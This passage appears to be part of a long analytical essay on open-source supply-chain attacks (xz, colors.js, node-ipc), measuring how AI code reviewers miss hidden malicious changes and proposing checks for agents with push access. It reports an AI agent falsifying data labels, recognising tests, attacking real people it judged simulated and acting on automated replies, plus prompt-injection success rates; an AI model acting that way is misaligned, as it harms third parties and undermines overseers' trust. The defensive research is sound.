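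A reviewer can also block a malicious change for the wrong reason. CodeRabbit blocked 24 of 31 malicious pull requests, but named the actual flaw in only 16. When it named a different problem, a maintainer could have fixed that problem, merged the change and still let the flaw in. In seven cases the evidence was in files the pull request did not change, and CodeRabbit identified none of those flaws.

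PRGuard with DeepSeek blocked slightly fewer of the 31 but identified 22 flaws. The comparison may favour PRGuard, because Chen and colleagues designed both the reviewer and the benchmark, and the reviewer had originally found 12 of the 31 flaws.

### Attacks mixed with honest work

Jia Tan spread the xz attack over several commits among much genuine work. Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *PRWeaver*, tested whether this makes an attack harder for AI reviewers to find. They built 208 working attacks on copies of ten open-source projects and presented each in four ways to three review tools, each of which ran with two different models:

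| How the attack arrived | Share detected |
|---|---|
| In one pull request | 42–79% |
| Split across several pull requests | 47–79% |
| Split, with 16 honest pull requests in between | 34–66% |
| Split, with each part inside an honest change | 29–69% |

Splitting an attack into parts did not by itself help the attacker, probably because each part gave the reviewer another chance to notice something. Combining each part with genuine work, under a description that covered both, lowered detection by 10 to 18 points.

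The number of changes under review at once mattered even more. The tools detected 50 to 60% of attacks when they reviewed one pull request at a time, but only 16 to 22% when they reviewed an attack together with 24 honest pull requests. A project that uses an AI reviewer should therefore have it examine each change separately instead of reviewing a whole release at once.

The reviewers sometimes saw the dangerous lines and still approved them. In one case, two changes together let a stolen login cookie keep working after the user reset their password. The reviewer described both changes correctly but treated them as a deliberate compromise between security and convenience.

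One of the three tools was GitHub's Copilot reviewer, whose approval can now count towards the number of approvals a repository requires. It detected 61 to 64% of the attacks that arrived in one pull request, and 51 to 54% of those placed inside otherwise honest changes. It ran with small models in this test, and a larger one might do better. At these rates, its approval alone is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with a change.

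### Would an AI reviewer have caught the xz backdoor?

All of PRWeaver's attacks were in ordinary Python or TypeScript code. In the xz attack, the repository held the unreadable test files but not the altered build script, so an AI reviewer would have had to examine the release archive or the compiled library to catch the attack.

*Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues, 2025) tested the second option by comparing the compiled library from the backdoored version 5.6.0 with one from an earlier, clean version. A standard tool found 79 functions that differed and turned them back into rough source code. A model then summarized each function and rated how sensitive its behaviour was. Finally, a model judged whether the update was malicious, based on the five highest-rated functions.

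GPT-5 correctly classified the update as malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini also ranked the backdoor's functions among the top five, but classified the update as benign when it used its own summaries. It classified the update correctly when it used GPT-5's summaries.

This is encouraging, but it is a single, famous case that may have been in GPT-5's training data. The method also needs a library that contains the backdoor, and many builds of xz did not produce one.

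Udeshi and colleagues also tested smaller models on 392 comparisons between versions of six other programs. Three quarters of the comparisons contained malware that the researchers had added. At its best, GPT-5 mini detected 64% of the malicious updates, and 98% of its alarms were correct, with roughly 4 false alarms among the 98 clean updates. In practice, nearly all updates are clean, so a much smaller share of its alarms would be correct.

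Finding a backdoor in a compiled program remains difficult for larger models too. In Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, a benchmark of 26 models, Claude Opus 4.6 came second, detecting backdoors with a 49% success rate, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37%.

Conventional programs can do some of this work without reading anyone's explanation. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes Foreman, a tool that checks which files each stage of a build opens. Given a rule that compiling xz must not involve its test files, Foreman flagged only the two files that contained the backdoor. The researchers wrote the rule after the attack was known, but it would be sensible for most projects.

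*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that runs the old and new versions of a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. It raises an alarm when the new version makes unusual requests to the operating system that the old one did not. In ten-minute tests, Lily detected on average 90% of backdoored commits and 83% of backdoored releases, with false alarms for 0.2% of honest commits and 4.3% of honest releases. Only 13 of the commits contained backdoors, so the 90% figure is uncertain. Kokkonis and colleagues expect that Lily would have prevented three real attacks, including the one on PHP, but xz is not among them. The xz backdoor would probably have been harder for Lily to trigger, because it stayed inactive unless sshd started in the normal way.

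### How much to rely on an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer is a useful additional check, since even a weak one will catch some changes that a tired maintainer would have merged. But it is a poor substitute for a second person's approval as long as it misses a fifth or more of the attacks in most of these tests. The newest models tested as reviewers, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, date from April 2026. Stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra have appeared since and may well miss fewer attacks.

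Even a stronger model cannot confirm a claim about something it cannot see. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend that a reviewer first list what the change's author claims and then test each claim against the code, the tests and the project's history. A project could also use the remedy that Alexopoulos and colleagues tested, which is to have the model judge the code once without any of the author's text. If the verdict changes when the model sees the description, a person should check whether the description is true before anyone merges the change.

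## What should an AI agent with write access check before it pushes?

If an AI reviewer wrongly approves a pull request, a person may still notice the problem before merging. An agent with write access can push a change that nobody else reads, and there may be little time to correct it afterwards. In the AsyncAPI attack, the malicious code was on npm 12 minutes after the push. Monitoring may also be too late. Gooding points out that OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra does not pause the agent, so a harmful action can be complete before anything stops it.

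An agent should therefore examine a change before pushing it. The known attacks suggest seven questions, each of which would have produced a worrying answer for at least one real change:

| Question | A change that shows its worth |
|---|---|
| Does the change do what its description claims? | The commit of 26 February 2024 that disabled Landlock while claiming to improve the check for it |
| Can people read the content, or regenerate it? | The test files that Jia Tan added on 23 February 2024 |
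| Does the release match the repository? | xz 5.6.0, whose archive contained an altered build script |
| Does the code act differently by place, time or machine? | node-ipc 10.1.1, which overwrote files only in Russia and Belarus |
| Does the change weaken a protection or move control of the project? | The July 2023 request to turn off ifunc in OSS-Fuzz's tests of xz |
| Who bears the effects, and can they undo them? | colors.js 1.4.1, which broke tools for people who had never heard of colors |
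| Who asked, through which channel, and is any supporting voice independent? | The pull request to myNetwork, which the same agent endorsed from a second account |

### Descriptions and unreadable files

An agent could have tested the Landlock commit by compiling its small test program on a machine that supports Landlock. The stray full stop would have caused a compilation error. Przymus and Durieux report that the developers of CMake, one of the systems for building xz, later considered hardening the command that runs such tests.

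Some commit descriptions are even easier to check. Collin's review notes on Tukaani cover a July 2023 commit that was supposed only to reorder some lines. His test sorts the removed and added lines together and prints any line that appears just once. If the commit only moved lines, each one appears twice and the test prints nothing. For some September 2023 commits that changed the style of quotation marks, he made the same change to the old lines and checked whether they still differed from the new ones.

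An agent can run such tests without relying on the author's explanation, which can mislead AI reviewers. But the tests confirm only that the description is accurate, and a change accurately described as reordering lines can still alter what a program does.

An inaccurate commit message is weak evidence of malice. Collin found good commits whose messages exaggerated a bug, named the wrong component or left a digit out of a bug number. An inaccuracy matters much more when it is about what the code does.

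For files that people cannot read, the agent can check whether they can be rebuilt from readable source files. xz's release archives contain translations in a binary format. Collin rebuilt these from the text files for three releases and got identical copies. The PDFs were harder to reproduce because they contain a timestamp and vary with the tool version, so he only checked that they looked normal and had the expected size.

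xz already had a good method for random test data. Debian's *create_compress_files.c*, a copy of a program from xz's own tests, starts from the same seed every time and so generates identical files on every machine. Jia Tan's test files came without such a program. Collin has since removed them, and his notes say that he left the test code for RISC-V in place in case somebody adds proper files together with a generator.

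### Comparing a release with its repository

Kekalainen (2025), a Debian developer, concludes in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* that a diligent packager could not reasonably have found the backdoor by comparing the archive with the repository. Even the clean archive of xz 5.8.1 contains many files that are not in the repository, including a 26,434-line configuration script and a 17,392-line change log. Another is a legitimate build-to-host.m4, so a file with that name in version 5.6.0 was not suspicious.

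The one small clue Kekalainen found was the altered file's serial number, which was 30, while copies in other Debian packages had numbers such as 3 or 5. To notice this, a packager would have had to compare the file with copies in unrelated packages, which Kekalainen considers far too much work to ask of anyone.

Checking the extra files is less work for an agent, which could regenerate them in a fresh environment with the same tool versions and exclude every file that came out identical. That should eliminate most of the 26,434 lines. The altered build-to-host.m4 would have remained because it matched no published version. The agent could have seen that the file's origin needed explaining without understanding the script.

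Harmless releases also have unexplained differences. In version 5.4.4, two change log entries pointed to commits that were not on the project's release branch. Jia Tan had prepared them in a different directory and then copied them over. Collin noticed but decided it wasn't worth making Jia Tan recreate the archives. An agent that blocked every mismatch would have held up this release.

Building from the repository avoids much of this work. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* records that Arch Linux switched to building its xz package from the repository on 28 March 2024, the day before Freund published his findings.

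### Conditions, protections and control

When code behaves differently on different machines, the agent should check whether the condition is relevant to the program's job. Plenty of legitimate code varies this way, and xz itself chooses functions to suit the processor. But a package that passes messages between programs has no evident reason to check which country it is running in.

Testing can miss malicious code that runs only under certain conditions, even when the tester suspects it is there. The malicious code in node-ipc ran only if a random check passed, so a single test from a Russian address would probably have found nothing. An agent that can read the code should therefore look for the condition first, then force it to be true in an isolated environment.

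There can also be good reasons to weaken a protection. In October 2023 Jia Tan turned off a memory check for more of xz's checksum code. Collin calls the setting "obviously scary" but necessary, because the code deliberately reads up to 15 bytes outside its data and ignores those bytes. The stated reason for the OSS-Fuzz request was also correct, yet that change helped hide the backdoor. So a true explanation isn't enough to justify pushing such a change. The agent should state which code the check will no longer cover and let a person decide whether that is acceptable.

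Outsiders can easily misjudge these changes too. In March 2024 Jia Tan shortened xz's instructions for reporting security flaws, and Collin had the impression that this caused a lot of speculation after the attack. But he had already asked for simpler templates for bug reports and pull requests, and he thought the shorter instructions were reasonable.

Control of a project often passes to someone else through changes that contain no code, such as a new contact address or a different owner for the website. Each of these changes in xz looked ordinary, and an agent handling one task at a time would not have seen them together. An agent should therefore look up earlier changes of the same kind, and ask the person who is losing control as well as the person who made the request. With colors, this would have meant asking DABH before removing DABH's access. With xz, it might have helped little,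 because Collin had agreed to much of the transfer.

### Consequences and requests

The worse the possible consequences, the more certain an agent should be before it acts. A commit on an unreleased branch is easier to undo than the colors release, and much easier than the file loss caused by node-ipc. An agent can reasonably accept more doubt about such a commit than about a release that thousands of computers will install automatically.

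There is some evidence that describing the consequences to an agent changes its behaviour. Gooding reports an experiment by Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In 20,000 other runs, the instructions explained what harm inaccurate data could do, and Astra never falsified labels. The original rate would have produced about 34 cases, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the task involved research data, not software, and Astra often showed signs of recognizing Apollo's tests as tests.

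The channel a request arrives through matters because agents read a lot of text that doesn't come from anyone entitled to instruct them. An issue, a code comment or an email may contain useful information about a bug, but it does not authorize a push. The security company Gray Swan tested whether instructions planted in such material could lead agents to take harmful actions such as stealing data. Gooding gives an estimated attack success rate of 8.5% for Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with 15 attempts per scenario. Astra's rate is clearly better, but still too high for an agent that can publish releases.

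Agents should also be careful about counting supporters, given the false supporter at myNetwork and the probable sockpuppets around xz. Evidence that an agent can check is worth more than an endorsement. For example, Demir could describe what happened when he ran the code, and anyone with a safe test environment could repeat the test.

### Push, propose, ask or decline

These answers can be matched to four responses:

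| What the agent found | Response |
|---|---|
| The answers are satisfactory, the task covers the change, and reverting it would undo the effects | Push |
| The agent can explain the change, but it affects security, the build process or many users | Open a pull request and leave the merge to a human |
| An answer depends on information or consent that only a person can give | Ask that person and wait |
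| The change would clearly harm people, or its explanation is false and nobody corrects it | Decline and say why |

The agent should base its response on the most worrying answer. If a release archive contains an unexplained script, six satisfactory answers to other questions don't make up for it. But a doubt about one part of a task need not stop the rest. If a maintainer asks for a spelling correction and a new security contact, the agent can push the correction and ask about the contact.

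A pull request helps most when someone other than the person who asked for the change reads it. In a project with one maintainer, it goes back to that same person. It still shows them the change and the agent's concerns before the release, and in a public repository other people can read them too.

An agent that declines to push a change should describe what it found without guessing about motives, because an accusation of sabotage would often be wrong. A message such as "This script is not in the repository and matches no published version" gives an honest maintainer something to fix.

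Agents can ask for permission too rarely or too often. The AISI simulations in which Astra attacked open-source projects are evidence of the first problem. The attacks became much rarer when the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access. A maintainer could similarly state in advance that an agent may correct documentation but may not publish releases or change contact addresses, so that the agent has to guess less often.

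How often developers tire of an agent's questions is hard to measure, but those who do can often switch the questions off, as Copilot CLI allows. An agent that asks one specific question about a release is more likely to get a considered answer than one that asks before every edit.

### Why an automated reply is not approval

In some of AISI's simulations, Astra went ahead after receiving only automated messages. An automated message shows that a program has run, but it isn't approval, which has to come from a person who is entitled to give it and knows what they are agreeing to.

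The bot that labelled the OSS-Fuzz request "ready to merge" followed its rules correctly, but it did not check what might go undetected without ifunc. Such a label is not adequate approval for a risky change, and neither is a passed test or a message that a request has arrived.

An approval is usable only if it comes from someone the agent already had reason to believe was entitled to decide, answers the question the agent asked, and applies to a particular version of the change. If somebody edits the change afterwards, the agent has to ask again. A second AI agent's agreement can't replace this approval, because the same person may control both agents.

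It can be hard to tell whether a person wrote a reply, as Demir found at myNetwork. For a release, the project can require a step the agent cannot perform, such as the two-factor approval in npm's staged publishing. For smaller changes, a reply from a known maintainer's account will usually have to be enough.

Silence isn't approval either. If an agent is working overnight and nobody answers, it can leave the change on a separate branch, write down its question and continue with other tasks. The maintainer loses a few hours, which is usually much less harmful than a bad release.

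### Two test files and a release

Suppose an agent is working for the xz project on 9 March 2024. Jia Tan, a co-maintainer, asks it to replace two binary test files, bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz and good-large_compressed.lzma, and then publish version 5.6.1 from an archive he has prepared. He says he made the old files with random data from his own machine, and used a constant seed for the new ones to make them easier to reproduce.

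This is close to what Jia Tan did himself that day. The agent does not know that the files contain a backdoor, and everyone in the project trusts Jia Tan.

| Question | What the agent could find | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change do what its description claims? | The explanation promises reproducible files, but there is no program to reproduce them | The change does replace two test files, as described |
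| Can people read or regenerate the content? | Nobody can do either | Many honest test files in xz were handmade and fail too |
| Does the release match the repository? | The archive contains a build script that matches no published version | The script, if the agent looks only for unfamiliar file names |
| Does it act differently by place, time or machine? | A build for Debian puts extra code in the library | Everything, if the agent tries only an ordinary build |
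| Does it weaken a protection or move control? | Nothing obvious | The new files stop a genuine warning from Valgrind |
| Who bears the effects, and can they undo them? | Users of any distribution that adopts 5.6.1, who may be unable to detect a break-in | Whether the release is malicious, since every xz release reaches many people |
| Who asked, and is the support independent? | A recognized maintainer, and real packagers who want the Valgrind errors fixed | Jia Tan's intentions |

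Asking who made the request would have been the least useful check here. Jia Tan was authorized to make releases, and the Red Hat packagers who had reported the errors were real people with a real problem. An agent that relied on identity and reputation would have gone ahead.

The agent would have learned much more by building a Debian package from Jia Tan's archive twice, once with the old pair of test files and once with the new pair, and comparing the two libraries. Test files should not affect the library that users install, so with a reproducible build and no backdoor, the two libraries would be identical. Here they should have differed, because the altered script extracted the backdoor from those files.

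The Valgrind errors were another clue. The release notes for 5.6.1 from XZ Utils (2024) attribute them to an ifunc bug that supposedly made the library "falsely report an invalid write". If that had been true, the previous day's source code change should have fixed the errors without any new test files. An agent that ran Valgrind on a Debian build with the new source code and the old test files would probably still have seen the errors.

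The agent should therefore neither push the files nor publish the archive. It should ask Jia Tan for the generator program and the seed, include Collin in the conversation, and wait. It could also offer to build a release itself, in a fresh environment, with the old test files and the two genuine crash fixes from 5 March, so that users get those fixes without delay.

The environment has to be fresh because the standard tools copy build-to-host.m4 from the machine they run on. An agent running on Jia Tan's computer might have picked up an altered copy and put it in the archive without anyone asking it to.

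An honest co-maintainer could answer the request for a generator in a few minutes, but Jia Tan would have had difficulty. Nobody chooses the bytes when a program expands a short seed into random data, so such a program could not produce a working backdoor unless it also contained one. He could have claimed that he had lost the program or made the files by hand, and neither claim would have been absurd in this project. But saying he had lost the program would have contradicted his reason for replacing the files, and saying he had made them by hand would have contradicted his account of how he made them.

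He could also have stopped using the agent and published the release himself, since an agent's refusal doesn't remove anyone's commit access. The main benefit would have been that Collin or a packager might have followed up the unanswered question, if the agent had asked it where they could see it.

### Fifty-seven alarms in 1,020 commits

Przymus and Durieux's study has numbers that help estimate how much work such checks take. Their dataset contains 1,020 commits from xz's repository, and the review after the attack confirmed eight malicious ones. They don't state which period or which authors the 1,020 cover, so the figure can't be taken as a count of Jia Tan's commits.

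Suppose an agent's check catches six of the eight malicious commits and wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,012. It then raises about 57 alarms, of which roughly one in nine is real. At 15 minutes each, a person would need about 14 hours to review them. The alarms would average about two a month over the 29 months between Jia Tan's first patch and the discovery of the backdoor.

This would have been well worth it to stop the xz attack, but most projects are not under attack. If the same check ran on 100 projects of this size and only xz contained malicious commits, it would raise about 5,100 alarms. About one in 850 would be real, and the maintainers of the other 99 projects would see only false alarms.

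A narrower check would have raised fewer alarms. Five of the eight malicious commits added or changed binary test files, so an agent that flagged only binary files without a generator would have flagged those five and ignored documentation, translations and ordinary code. It would have missed the misleading Valgrind fix, but properly investigating one flagged file could have exposed the rest of the attack.

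The agent can also do most of the checking itself before it involves anyone. If it regenerates a file and gets an identical copy, it doesn't need to ask about that file. The 5% in this example should then refer to the questions that reach a person, and the agent can run its own tests much more often.

### Objections to scrutiny by agents

Agents cannot read a contributor's intent, but people could not read Jia Tan's either. A binary file without a generator needs an explanation whether or not its author is honest. The inability to read intent matters more when the malicious change is in readable code. An attacker can introduce a subtle memory error under a plausible description, with no unusual files or conditions, and satisfy most of the seven questions. The agent then has to recognize the flaw in the code, and AI reviewers still miss many such flaws.

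Another objection is that suspicion slows honest work and can drive contributors away. This is a good reason to limit questions, but many checks need not involve the contributor. An agent could compare archives itself, as Collin did with version 5.4.5, and ask only about the differences it cannot resolve.

The maintainer is responsible for what an agent pushes, but the agent should not simply do as it is told, because a maintainer can take meaningful responsibility only for changes they understand. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* notes that the Landlock commit names Collin as its committer, and suggests that he probably overlooked the stray full stop. His name on the commit did not mean that he had knowingly accepted its effect. An agent that compiled the test program and reported the failure would have given him the information he needed and left the decision to him.

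The maintainer is also responsible for limiting what the agent can do, since a malfunctioning or manipulated agent may skip its own checks. AISI drew a similar lesson from the myNetwork incident, that good containment should not rely on the model to stay within its boundaries. For example, an agent that only corrects documentation doesn't need the ability to publish releases.

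## What should an agent do when a project's real owner asks for a harmful change?

Suppose Marak Squires had used an AI agent to sabotage colors.js in January 2022. He asks it to add an infinite loop, number the release 1.4.1 and publish it on npm. He owns the project, describes the loop accurately, and says that large companies have profited from unpaid work for long enough.

Most of the checks that could have exposed the xz backdoor would not flag this change. Anyone can read the code, the release will match the repository, and the person entitled to run the project has decided to make the change. The only worrying result is that it will break downstream users' programs.

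The agent might wonder whether someone has stolen the owner's account, as some developers did when the colors package broke. If it would refuse the same request from Squires, the package's real owner, it doesn't have to find out. Its decision then depends on how far an owner's authority goes.

### The owner's side

Squires published colors under the MIT licence, which many open-source projects use. It lets anyone use, change and sell the software without paying. The software comes "as is", without any warranty, and its authors accept no liability for damage. Downloading colors gave users no contract with Squires, so he didn't owe them further work or new versions.

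Users could also have protected themselves by pinning version 1.4.0 or reading each new release before installing it. Fan and colleagues quote a developer who argued that anyone who suffered serious disruption was to blame for it, because nobody had forced them to install the latest version without checking it.

Squires could also call the loop a protest. American courts have treated source code as a form of speech, and many respectable protests inconvenience strangers, as when a rail strike stops passengers who have no say over the drivers' pay. An unpaid maintainer can't strike effectively, because the old code keeps working without him. Cheong, Kula and Treude (2023) point out in *Ethical Considerations Towards Protestware* that a programmer can have an impact alone that traditional protesters usually need a mass movement to achieve. That appeals to somebody who has already complained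 in public and asked for money without success.

### The users' side

These arguments show that Squires was entitled to stop maintaining his software, but they give much weaker support for his publishing a release meant to break things.

Automatic updates work only because users trust that a maintainer's version number honestly describes the release. The loop reached so many people because Squires gave a release he knew was harmful the version number of a harmless fix. The users who accepted such fixes were perhaps too trusting, but they hadn't agreed to sabotage.

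The licence doesn't supply that agreement either. A warranty disclaimer covers the risk that the software turns out to be bad, and it would be strange to read it as also covering damage the author intended. Similarly, someone who takes free food from a neighbour accepts the risk that it has gone off, but not the risk that the neighbour has put something in it.

The comparison with a strike also has a weakness. Strikers withhold their own labour, while Squires changed what happened on other people's computers. Strike organizers also have to persuade many colleagues to join, which weeds out some bad ideas, whereas a maintainer with a publishing account can act alone.

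The harm fell largely on the wrong people. The loop affected large companies and students alike, and Retool, the startup Squires had complained about, had competed with faker, not colors. Other people had also written parts of colors. "There are 44 contributors to this project, it is their code, not his", one developer objected in a post that Fan and colleagues quote. This overstates the legal claim, since the contributors had allowed others to change the code, but Squires did use their work against the people they had written it for.

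### What developers thought at the time

Fan and colleagues labelled 684 posts from GitHub, Reddit and Hacker News about protests in two packages, colors and es5-ext. In March 2022, the maintainer of es5-ext, a JavaScript package with nearly 13 million downloads a week, added a call for peace for people who installed the package in Russia. Of the posts, 21% opposed the protest they discussed, 11% supported it and 68% took no clear side. Moral arguments appeared in 19% of posts and legal ones in 8%.

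Those who took a side were about two to one against. But 578 of the posts concerned colors, so the result mostly reflects opinions of the loop. It also reflects only the people who chose to post, many of them presumably because something had just stopped working.

Discussion of the es5-ext protest was less technical than discussion of the colors protest. According to *Going Viral* (2024), opinions made up 50.3% of the posts about colors and technical matters 44.6%. For es5-ext the figures were 77.3% and 22.6%, probably because es5-ext had broken nothing and so left few technical problems to discuss.

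Few developers acted on their disapproval. Of the 146 repositories that depended on colors, 77% made no change to that dependency. Fan and colleagues suggest that some developers considered the protest benign or had no good alternative. A more important reason may be that npm removed the bad versions within days, after which a project could keep using 1.4.0 without doing anything.

### Three ethical theories and a gap

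Cheong and colleagues apply three common approaches to protestware, and each of them brings out something that the others miss.

Under Kant's duty ethics, you should act only on a rule that you could want everybody to follow. Cheong and colleagues apply this test by imagining sabotage in all 2,215,398 packages then on npm. The registry would be useless, so they conclude that injecting malicious code fails the test. A harmless notice might pass, since a notice in every package could help bring about social change.

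The better Kantian objection to sabotage by update is that it depends on other maintainers not doing it. If everyone did, users would stop accepting updates automatically and the loop would reach no one. Stopping work doesn't exploit other people's good behaviour in this way. Asking only whether the result would be terrible if everyone did the same misses this difference. It would also be terrible if every unpaid maintainer stopped work on the same day, yet hardly anybody thinks that volunteers therefore have to carry on.

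A consequentialist adds up the benefits and harms to everyone, but a maintainer can't know who depends on a package. Cheong and colleagues raise the possibility that a protest disables life support machines in a hospital, and doubt that anyone could quantify it. The benefits are just as hard to estimate. This uncertainty counts more heavily against breaking software than against showing a message, which someone can usually remove in about an hour.

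The third approach, principlism, comes from medical ethics and has four principles: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Autonomy supports both sides, because the maintainer has a right to decide what goes into the code and users have a right to decide what runs on their computers. Squires's action is hard to defend on grounds of justice, even if his complaint was fair, because much of the harm fell on people other than the companies he was protesting against.

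Cheong and colleagues divide protestware into a malignant form, which damages or takes control of a user's device without consent, and a benign form, which raises awareness without causing harm. The loop in Colors fits neither well, because it did harm but didn't damage anyone's device. They were writing about political protest and set aside sabotage for personal or economic reasons, so the gap is more a limit of scope than a mistake. But an agent that has to answer a particular request needs more than these two categories.

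### Five things an owner might ask for

An owner with a grievance can stop working, withdraw the package, make it show a message, make it fail, or make it destroy data. These acts differ in whether users hear about them, whether users have agreed, who suffers, and whether anyone can undo the effects:

| Act | Example | Disclosure | Users' consent | Who is affected | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
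| Stopping work | Squires's refusal in 2020 to support companies for free | Public announcement | Not needed, as existing versions keep working | All users, slowly | Yes, anyone may fork the code |
| Withdrawing a package | left-pad, 2016 | No useful warning | None, but nobody had promised to supply it forever | Anyone whose next installation needs it | Yes, once somebody republishes it |
| Showing a message | es5-ext and node-ipc 11, 2022 | Visible in public code, and in node-ipc's documentation | Doubtful for people who got it as a dependency | Computers set to Russian time zones (es5-ext), or all users (node-ipc) | Yes, by deleting or ignoring it |
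| Breaking function | colors 1.4.1, 2022 | None in advance, then a mock bug report | None | Anyone whose version range accepted it | Yes, apart from the lost time |
| Destroying data | node-ipc 10.1.1, 2022 | Disguised | None | Computers with Russian or Belarusian addresses | Only with a backup |

Left-pad was an 11-line package that added spaces to text. Its author, Azer Koçulu, removed it and more than 250 others from npm after npm gave the name of one of his packages to a company. Builds failed around the world until npm restored the package a few hours later.

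How an owner delivers a change can matter more than the change itself. If Squires had published the loop as version 2.0.0, with a note that this version did nothing useful, projects that accepted ^1.4.0 would not have received it. The release would have been an unusual way to stop work on the package. Squires came close to this with Faker 6.6.6, the empty package.

Unlike some other changes, destroying users' data doesn't become acceptable when the project discloses it. No user would knowingly agree to it, and the people who read the release notes are rarely the ones who lose their files.

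Targeting is harder to assess. Narrow targeting normally reduces harm, but choosing victims by country makes it less fair, because it harms people for where they live rather than for anything they have done. The methods are also crude, and the list of Russian time zones in es5-ext included Simferopol, in Crimea, the Ukrainian region that Russia annexed in 2014.

### npm's rules and GitHub's

Owners have had less freedom to withdraw packages since the left-pad incident. Under npm's unpublishing policy, an owner can remove a package within 72 hours of publishing it if no other public package depends on it. After that, the package must also have had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and have only one owner. Squires could not have withdrawn colors under these rules, because it was far too popular.

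However, he could have deprecated the package. Deprecation shows a warning in the owner's own words, even when the package is installed as a dependency of something else.

npm bans malware, and GitHub suspended Squires under that rule. GitHub's own acceptable use policies forbid using the site to support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, which GitHub defines to include downtime, denial of service and loss of data. The loop caused denial of service and Miller's code was capable of causing loss of data. Neither platform makes an exception for owners. But GitHub's rule applies to unlawful attacks, and whether an owner's sabotage is unlawful is less clear than one might expect.

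### The law on damaging computers

The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to knowingly transmit code and, by doing so, intentionally cause damage without authorization to a protected computer. In practice, almost any computer with an internet connection is protected. Damage includes any impairment of the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. Overwritten files clearly qualify, and an endless loop plausibly does too, because it makes programs unavailable.

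Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers unauthorized acts that impair a computer or hinder access to data. Recklessness is enough for liability, so a maintainer could not escape it by saying the change wasn't aimed at anyone in particular.

A maintainer's best defence would be that users authorized the package to run by installing it themselves. A prosecutor would answer that they had authorized only a program that colours text or passes messages. The prosecutor's argument seems stronger, but the question remains open until a court decides such a case.

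There appears to be no publicly known prosecution of a maintainer for protestware, including Squires and Miller. The most similar convictions are of employees. In 2025 an American jury convicted Davis Lu, a developer at the manufacturer Eaton, who had used his legitimate access to plant endless loops that crashed the company's servers and code that locked out his colleagues once Eaton disabled his account. He was sentenced to four years in prison. Lawful access is therefore no defence to intentional damage, but the Lu case doesn't settle whether the same holds for someone like Squires, who changed his own package, which other people then downloaded, rather than attacking his employer's machines.

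The lack of prosecutions is only weak evidence that protestware is legal, because victims live in many countries, most lost only a few hours, and it is hard to prove who lost files to node-ipc. Cheong and colleagues also call the legal status of protestware ambiguous because protestware crosses borders.

A disclaimer in the licence can't make a crime legal, and it may not protect against a lawsuit either. German law, for example, does not let people exclude liability for intentional harm in advance.

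### What Anthropic wants Claude to do

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its general-access models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won’t violate safety codes that protect others". Claude acts on behalf of its users and the businesses that deploy it, but it should also consider the interests of third parties, who can't give it instructions.

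They also want Claude to respect a user's right to decide about things "within their own life and purview". Squires's purview included the colors repository but not the servers of people who had installed some other tool.

Askell and Carlsmith list factors that affect how much weight a possible harm deserves, including how likely, severe, widespread and reversible it is, whether anyone consented, and whether Claude would cause it directly. For the colors request, the harm is nearly certain and very widespread, nobody has consented, and the agent would publish the release itself. However, the harm is mostly reversible, which reduces its weight.

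The list also includes whether Claude's help makes any difference. Squires could have written the loop in a minute, which is probably the best argument for complying. But a contractor who ignores the safety code is still to blame, even if the client would otherwise have done the work himself. The same argument would also excuse helping with nearly any simple act of sabotage.

Direct harm counts as worse than harm that someone else later causes. In one of their comparisons, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. An agent that publishes the loop is like the locksmith who breaks in, while one that explains to Squires how npm chooses versions is closer to the teacher. The agent can reasonably give that explanation because it is already in the manuals.

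Askell and Carlsmith also suggest imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message. If 1,000 developers ask for an infinite loop, most of them are probably testing whether their program recovers from one, so Claude should help. If 1,000 owners ask for such a loop in a patch release of a package with millions of users, it is hard to think of an innocent reason for any of the requests.

They worry equally about too much caution, and write that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. An agent that refused to help Squires leave his project or explain why he was leaving would fail him without protecting anyone.

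### What OpenAI wants GPT to do

OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent. Minimizing harm is one of the five values behind the new version. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action. Another value, care, includes considering the circumstances of the people affected.

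*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) describes most of OpenAI's rules as defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. How an agent should respond to the colors request therefore depends on whether a firm limit covers it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that the rules no user can override now put more emphasis on not violating applicable laws and less on preventing physical harm. OpenAI also moved the rule about controlling and communicating side effects to a level where users can explicitly override it. This may change little in practice. But if Squires told the agent that he wanted the side effects, the agent could no longer refuse on the basis of that rule and would have to rely on the law or the general aim of minimizing harm. Those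 give it a strong basis for refusing to wipe files, but a weaker one for refusing to add the loop, since no court seems to have ruled on a case like it.

Under another passage that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a test. This is relevant to the incidents at AISI, where models attacked real people after deciding that the people were simulated. An agent following this rule could not excuse publishing the loop by reasoning that no real maintainer would ask for it.

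OpenAI is more reluctant than Anthropic to let a model act on its own view of the common good. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, published before the October revision, describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. If models chose which instructions to obey based on what is good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for everybody.

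This is a good reason for an agent not to judge the cause behind a protest. An agent that will add a notice against a war should not refuse a similar notice just because it disagrees with the politics. The same reason does little to justify publishing the loop. An agent can refuse to publish it because of what it would do on other people's machines, without taking a view on whether companies should pay maintainers.

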